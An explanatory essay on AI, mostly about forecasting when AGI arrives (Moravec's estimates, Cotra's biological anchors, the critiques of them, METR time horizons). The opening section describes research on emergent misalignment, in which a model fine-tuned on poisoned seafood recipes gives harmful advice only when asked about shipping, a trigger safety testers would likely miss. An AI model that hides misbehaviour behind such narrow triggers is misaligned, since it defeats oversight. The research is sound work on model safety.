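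Adding good data helps, but it can also hide the problem. According to Betley and colleagues, the OpenAI team found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples to cause emergent misalignment. But Evans's group trained a model mostly on ordinary recipes, with a small share of fish and seafood recipes that contained poison. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry, a subject safety testers would be unlikely to think of asking about.

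### If only some characters are within easy reach

Another reading is that architecture and pretraining limit which characters a model can easily adopt, and fine-tuning selects one of them. This would explain why a few hundred or a few thousand examples can change so much, and why different kinds of bad advice lead to similar results. It would also make a model's aims look more predictable, because if researchers knew which characters it could easily adopt and which examples led to each, they could warn a developer before a fine-tuning went wrong.

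On this reading, builders should think about safety when they choose the pretraining text. Evans points out that the internet contains few descriptions of a very capable, helpful AI and many stories in which AI turns against people. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Tice and colleagues, who found that what a model learns about AI in pretraining still influences its behaviour later. Adding more descriptions of capable, helpful AI might therefore make it easier for a model to adopt a trustworthy character. Builders could also monitor the internal features that go with bad characters.

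This plan depends on the character driving the model's actions. Some people suspect that a language model has aims of its own and only plays the assistant. If so, studying the character could be misleading. Evans guesses that today's models have little agency apart from the characters they play.

The two readings are compatible, since pretraining could supply the characters and fine-tuning could determine which one appears. The second explains more, because the first does not account for why fine-tuning a model on flawed code would lead it to praise Nazis. But most of the evidence for the second reading concerns pretraining, and hardly any concerns architecture. Someone who knew only that a system was a transformer could not predict whether it would help its users or deceive them.

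Both interpretations are based on models that learned from human writing. An AGI that did not learn from human writing would have no human characters, good or bad, to draw on. Its builders would need other evidence of its aims, such as the reward function that Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have.

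## Biological anchors: dating AGI from the size of the brain

Some forecasters take only one number from the brain, the amount of computing it does. If a machine needs about as much computing as a brain to match it, and computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, they can work out when someone will be able to afford one. This method doesn't require a wiring map or a theory of learning, but it assumes that by then people will have found a way to use computing roughly as well as the brain does. The best-known forecast of this kind, from 2020, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2052. That date now looks too late, mainly because of an input unrelated to the brain.

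### Moravec's retina

In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer see, and its slowness convinced him that AI researchers needed far more computing power. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that only the right ideas were missing.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating the brain's computing power in the 1980s. The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion, and engineers had written programs that do the same. Those programs would need about a billion operations a second to match the retina. Moravec scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled it by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. This tenfold difference moves the predicted date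 of AGI by only five years if the cost of transistors falls 100-fold every decade, as Moravec's early chart showed.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec seems to have expected humanlike machines in about 2028. He later summarised the book as predicting humanlike performance from $10,000 personal computers in forty years (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, 1998). In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue, Moravec instead predicts strong AI for about 2010, but that date seems to be about hardware. In the book, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

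The kind of machine matters because AI researchers rarely got to use the biggest computers. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that did over 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $6 million. Moravec's hardware forecast had come true early, but the machine wasn't available for robotics, and nobody knew how to make it intelligent. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec had already moved the date for a robot with human intellect to 2040.

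### Cotra's six anchors

Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a humanlike mind. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing needed to train one, which is usually far more than running it takes. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would probably have to be about as smart as people. Scott Alexander goes through her calculation in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

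Cotra's report starts with an estimate of the brain's computing power by Joe Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. If each passes on about one pulse a second, and each pulse counts as about one arithmetic operation (FLOP), the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Carlsmith's range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra assumed that AI would be about ten times less efficient than the brain and would need 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.

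She then estimated the total computation for training in six ways, called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for the 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10¹⁵ parameters, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
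| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, feedback after a long time | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ FLOP a second each, for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is how long a learner has to wait to find out whether an action worked. Someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second, but someone starting a company may have to wait ten years. Cotra used scaling laws to estimate the amount of training from the number of parameters.

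The highest estimate is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. The lifetime anchor is only about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so if it were right, someone would probably have built human-level AI by accident soon afterwards. The evolution anchor treats every animal that ever lived as a nematode (roundworm), because other animals hardly affect the total. The weights on the six anchors add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% is not assigned to any of them.

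### One anchor worked through

The medium-horizon network, which has the largest weight, needs 10³³ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷, so training would have cost $10¹⁶, many times more money than exists. Cotra expected three things to close the gap:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.
- The price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years.
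- The most anyone would spend on training one system would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of about 1% of a country's GDP.

The table takes 2.5 years for the first of these.

| Year | Computation needed (FLOP) | Cost of training | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10³² | $625 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | 6.3 × 10³¹ | $39 trillion | $6 billion |
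| 2035 | 1.6 × 10³¹ | $2.4 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | $153 billion | $181 billion |

If t is the number of years after 2020, the cost meets the budget when

10¹⁶ × 2^(−0.8t) = 10⁹ × 2^((t − 5)/2)

which gives t = 19.8, just before 2040. Cotra used wide ranges instead of single numbers and gave some weight to much more demanding anchors. Her overall result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

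In this example, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only about two and a half years, because the gap between cost and budget shrinks quickly. The rates matter more, since an error in a rate compounds every year. When Alexander changed the weights, the spending and growth assumptions and both halving times together, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but some of those changes made the date earlier while others made it later.

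### Can a brain date a machine?

Cotra's calculation assumes that people will find methods within about a factor of ten of the brain's efficiency, and that computing power will then be the main limit. On this view, building AGI would take more computing power and better general learning methods, but very little neuroscience. The forecast covers only whether such a system will work, not what goals it will pursue.

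Yudkowsky objects that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they know little about the second and almost nothing about the third. Alexander compares the method to the reasoning of a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do the same once they are as big as the Moon.

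Yudkowsky also argued that brains and chips compute too differently for us to infer how much computing an AI needs from how much a brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so any task a person does in a moment can take at most about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another each second, and a fast sequence of steps can imitate many slow parallel ones, whereas the reverse is often impossible. He concluded that a skilled enough designer could build a mind with much less computing than a brain uses, while someone without the right ideas might fail with any amount.

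Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had not assumed AGI would come from the methods whose cost she estimated. He saw her estimate as more like a soft upper bound on when AGI will arrive, because by the time someone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have built AGI that way or found a cheaper way. Cotra still treated her median as a central estimate because she thought other errors could make it too early. For example, developers might have enough computing power but lack the right data.

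This works well if machines need less computing than brains, since that would only bring the date forward. It doesn't help if brute force would never work, and Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't. He guessed that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something not far from the GPT design would probably succeed, given enough computing and decades of further innovation. So far Karnofsky's guess has held up better. Language models are far beyond GPT-4, and most are still transformers. But developers have also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning before each answer, so their progress isn't a pure test of scaling.

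Yudkowsky also objected that the report's median was thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years in the future, and Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's model had enough adjustable parts to produce whatever date felt reasonable. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years, and that several people who used the same report had arrived at fifteen or less. If so, the model doesn't force a particular answer, but it also doesn't narrow the answer down much.

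### The input that was wrong

In February 2026, Alexander compared the forecast with what had happened since, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card, which used Epoch AI data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they did not account for companies also training their largest models for longer. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%, or a tripling.

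Together, these errors led Cotra and Davidson to underestimate the growth of effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently algorithms use it. They expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, the expected rate gives growth of about 600 times and the actual rate about 140,000 times. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AGI became 2030. The worked example above shifts similarly. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress, from a doubling of efficiency every 2.5 years to a tripling every year, moves its date from just before 2040 to 2030.

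Cotra based the rate mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a broad, unfamiliar task to be harder. But AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and progress looks slower when the target is easy, as in the comparison of LSTMs with transformers. Her adjustment explains only part of the error, since even the study's rate would have put the date in the worked example at 2035.

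Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist, a critic, pointed this out at the time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later argued that she should have used a range of rates instead of a single value, which would have given more probability to early dates. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median date to about 2040.

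A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found a different problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra applied her estimate of the efficiency gap between AI and the brain to the algorithms of 2020, then assumed the gap would shrink as algorithms improved. But she based the estimate largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040 and so can't show how good algorithms were in 2020. If the same gap had applied in 2000, twenty years of halvings would have made it 256 times smaller by 2020, and the date in the worked example would come about six years earlier.

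Alexander finds the history mostly encouraging, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that still looks good. He is right about the inputs, which people can now check against data, but nobody can yet check the date the forecast predicts. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many people now expect, though they could all be wrong about how much computing AGI needs.

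### Forecasts without a brain

Newer forecasts mostly extrapolate from what AI systems can already do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

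This horizon differs from Cotra's, which is how long a learner waits for feedback. Alexander uses METR's results to judge which of her horizons was realistic, but a model could learn to do a month-long task from feedback on much shorter tasks.

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) in about nine and a half months, by September 2027.

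The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate that would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

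The tasks may also be easier for AI than real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay any predicted date by about a year and a half, but Naam says the gap is growing.

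The AI Futures Project drew mainly on different evidence when it shortened its forecasts in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Under the forecasters' own model, less than three months old, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that, unless people deliberately slow development, all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, defined as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

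That is a big change to base largely on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Past forecasting errors are still a reason to take early dates seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, including forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics, though leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. But progress on tests doesn't make a system good at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models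 on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

### Waiting for a new paradigm

All these trends could stop if language models can't become AGI and people have to invent something else, as Byrnes expects. In May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argued that this wouldn't necessarily put AGI far off. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If an approach has gone unreplaced for a years, the chance that it will last at least t more is

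a / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old, so there was an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same formula gives a 25% chance within about five years. So even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance of that size should take seriously the possibility that it will arrive by the early 2030s.

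Alexander considers two objections. The first is that new paradigms might get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas, but the number of researchers is growing very fast, and AI can increasingly help them. The second is that a new paradigm might take years to become useful, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist. If language models stall, he expects companies to try the alternatives they already have and find one that works within months. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it assumes one of those alternatives will work.

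The step from a new paradigm to AGI is also too quick, because an advance as important as the transformer might solve a different problem, or AGI might need two or three such advances. The dates depend on how basic the advance has to be. Alexander's timeline puts multi-layer neural networks in 1967, so if AGI needs an advance as basic as that one, the formula gives a 25% chance within about 20 years and a 50% chance within 59. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain, the one general intelligence we know of, is itself a neural network.
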